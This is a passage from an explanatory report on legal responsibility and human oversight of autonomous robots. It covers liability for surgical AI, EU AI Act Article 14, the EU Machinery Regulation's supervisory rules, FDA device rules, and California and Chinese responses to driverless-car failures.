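By this test, Uber's operator deserves some of the blame, and Cruise's remote staff deserve none for the dragging itself. They may still be responsible for what happened afterwards, when the company's response team did not get a clear account of what the staff had seen.

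The time people are given to respond has to reflect how they behave in practice. Drivers in a simulator took up to about 26 seconds to resume control, so an employer can't reasonably expect everyone to do it in three seconds. A supervisor with 40 robots may also lack time when several need help at once, even if each robot gives plenty of warning.

A supervisor's authority to stop a robot depends on the employer as well as the controls. A worker who loses pay whenever a false alarm stops the production line has a strong reason not to press the stop button. Employers control most of the conditions supervisors work under, including pay, training and working hours, so responsibility should shift from the supervisor to the employer when the employer doesn't provide the means to do the job.

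### Surgeon, hospital and maker

*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent account of liability in surgery. This white paper for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) divides the duties among three parties.

| Party | When it could be liable |
|---|---|
| Maker | It designed or tested the system badly, or did not warn users of known limits |
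| Hospital | It did not vet the system, monitor it, update it or withdraw it when it performed poorly |
| Surgeon | The surgeon followed a bad recommendation that a reasonably careful surgeon would have recognised as wrong |

Several parties can be liable for one injury. A maker might train its software on poor data, a hospital might miss a decline in the software's performance, and a surgeon might then accept a wrong suggestion. Contracts can also change who pays, because a maker may disclaim liability or have the hospital agree to cover the maker's losses.

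Courts have rarely ruled on surgical AI, but Hashimoto and colleagues expect surgeons to remain responsible for their judgement. Courts have been reluctant to let doctors blame a tool, and have held them liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software. Rejecting the machine's advice may not protect them either. In a survey of the public, doctors who refused an AI recommendation to depart from standard care were no safer from blame when the patient did badly.

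Requiring a surgeon's approval doesn't guarantee that anyone will be liable for a mistake. The surgeon's duty is harder to apply to wrong suggestions that many surgeons would accept. In the still-image test, surgeons accepted about 61% of the wrong cuts they judged. If a reasonably careful surgeon would probably have made the same mistake, a court might find that the surgeon was not negligent. The patient would then have to show that the maker or the hospital was at fault, which is difficult if neither the software's reasoning nor its test results are open to inspection.

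Surgeons can also be liable for what they fail to tell patients. Hashimoto and colleagues want surgeons to explain what the AI does, what could go wrong, how they can override it, and their experience with it. They also suggest formal certification for particular tools. A surgeon who lacked certification and did not tell the patient could then have breached the duty to obtain informed consent, even if the operation itself met the usual standard. However, the white paper deals mostly with AI that advises a surgeon. When a robot makes the cut itself, the surgeon's main decision may be whether to use it at all, and the case against the maker is then stronger.

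### A person, a capability or a result

Rules for robots can require that a person be present or reachable, that a person be able to intervene, or that the robot achieve a certain result. Most rules combine these requirements. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | When it applies | What it mainly demands |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | From 2 August 2028 for medical devices in its high-risk class | The capability to intervene |
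| EU Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | The capability to monitor and stop the machine remotely |
| US device regulation | Now | A result, and usually a licensed practitioner to direct the device's use |
| California's driverless car rules | Adopted in April 2026, with some duties from July | Qualified people, and limits on companies that perform badly |
| China's halt to new permits | Announced in April 2026 | A result, judged through safety reviews |

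### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for certain sensitive purposes, as well as AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, when that product needs an outside safety assessment. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires designers to make these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

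As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

This article mainly requires a capability. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither requires someone to approve every action. The lawmakers did require such a check for one use, the remote identification of people from their faces or other physical traits, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. They set no similar rule for irreversible surgical cuts.

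Article 14 covers information and authority better than time. It sets no minimum warning period, although a regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective if nobody can respond fast enough. The last item on the list is hard to apply to a surgical arm halfway through a blood vessel, which has no safe state to stop in, so the designer would have to provide another way to intervene. Making people aware of automation bias may not help much, since people who had seen a machine fail checked it more carefully than those who had only been warned.

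The explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* adds that, where appropriate, systems should have built-in limits that they can't override. A boundary around the tissue that a robot may cut, for example, would work even when the supervisor was looking elsewhere.

The duties could also create a moral crumple zone. If a system does harm, it will matter how closely the person overseeing it followed the maker's instructions, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. A maker could write instructions that no tired supervisor could follow for eight hours, then cite them to blame the supervisor after an accident.

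These duties do not yet apply to high-risk robots. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site. Lawmakers said they did this because technical standards and national authorities were late. A model already on sale by the relevant date is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, and the maker can keep selling new units. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A surgical robot that reaches the market in July 2028 could therefore remain exempt from Article 14 for years if its design does not change significantly.

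Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess medical devices, explains that these devices remain directly under the AI Act. But a European Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the medical device rules the main framework instead, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The Council of the European Union (2026) reports that the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

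### Machines that work without a driver

The EU's Omnibus removed machinery, including industrial robots, from the direct reach of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. That regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, it also covers Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, a post-Brexit agreement.

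The Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026) has rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless vehicle that moves parts around a factory. Where relevant, the machine must have a "supervisory function", which lets a supervisor receive information and give a few orders remotely. The supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly, but the machine must not run when the function is off.

The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These orders must work only when the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or through a camera, and the machine's protective devices are operational. These limits are sensible because they reduce the harm a supervisor can do by intervening wrongly. The machine must also keep performing its own safety functions when it receives a remote order. It must work in a guarded zone, detect people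 and obstacles, or do both if the risk requires it.

The hardest requirement to meet may be that the machine alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations, current or imminent. A factory vehicle that missed a hazard, as Waymo's cars missed some freeway closures, would give no alert, and a supervisor who was not watching would have no reason to look. Safety would then depend more on the guarded zone and the obstacle sensors than on the supervisor.

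Bomb-disposal robots probably fall outside these rules. The Commission's original 2021 proposal excluded machines built specifically for military or police purposes, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*. Teams would then depend on their own procedures and on professional standards such as those of the United Nations.

### Surgical robots in the United States

The FDA decides whether a surgical robot may go on sale. Most have reached the market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already sold legally. The new device must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. A robot that chose and made its own cuts would probably raise such questions, so its maker would have to take a more demanding route and supply new evidence.

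US rules for surgical robots mainly require a result rather than a particular method of control. The FDA has no general rule that a surgeon must approve each movement, and it already allows some autonomy in robots that mill bone to a plan. But federal rules define a prescription device as one that is safe only under the supervision of a licensed practitioner, and surgical robots are normally prescription devices. The practitioner directs the device's use but doesn't have to steer it. State law also matters when the practitioner is far away, because, as Jacobs points out, operating on patients in different US states requires a licence for each state.

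Learned policies raise another problem, because the maker may want to retrain them after approval. Hashimoto and colleagues describe an FDA framework for medical AI software in which the maker submits a plan of expected changes in advance, then makes those changes without a new application. The framework was designed for stand-alone software, but in 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to approve such plans for devices in general. For a surgical robot, the plan would have to show how the maker will check that retraining that improves performance on one kind of anatomy hasn't worsened it on another.

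### Driverless cars in California and China

Jacobs worries that driverless cars leave no driver responsible for the people around them. California addresses this by holding the company responsible. Its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Police can now cite the company for a moving violation when nobody is driving, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Since 1 July, police have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech.

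The rules require companies to begin testing with a safety driver in the car, according to Digital Policy Alert. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that remote staff must meet licensing and training standards, whether they drive the cars or only assist them. Training might have helped the worker who misjudged the school bus, but it would have done little for the cars stuck in the blackout queue.

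Other provisions deal more directly with the blackout. Since July, companies have had new emergency response duties, and local officials can keep the cars out of an area during an emergency. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments had asked for a similar power. Companies must also report system failures and immobilised cars, which should make it harder to describe hundreds of stoppages as a small number of instances. The department can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions, as it did with its November freeway ban.

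China responded more broadly after the Wuhan outage, suspending new licences for cars that drive themselves without a person ready to take over and telling local governments to strengthen safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The halt stopped companies from expanding their fleets or starting new tests, but it did not order them to put a supervisor in each car. It also affected Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide, although the stalled cars were Baidu's. A halt this broad is hard on companies with more robust systems, but it is reasonable as a temporary measure if regulators don't yet know whether other fleets could fail in the same way.
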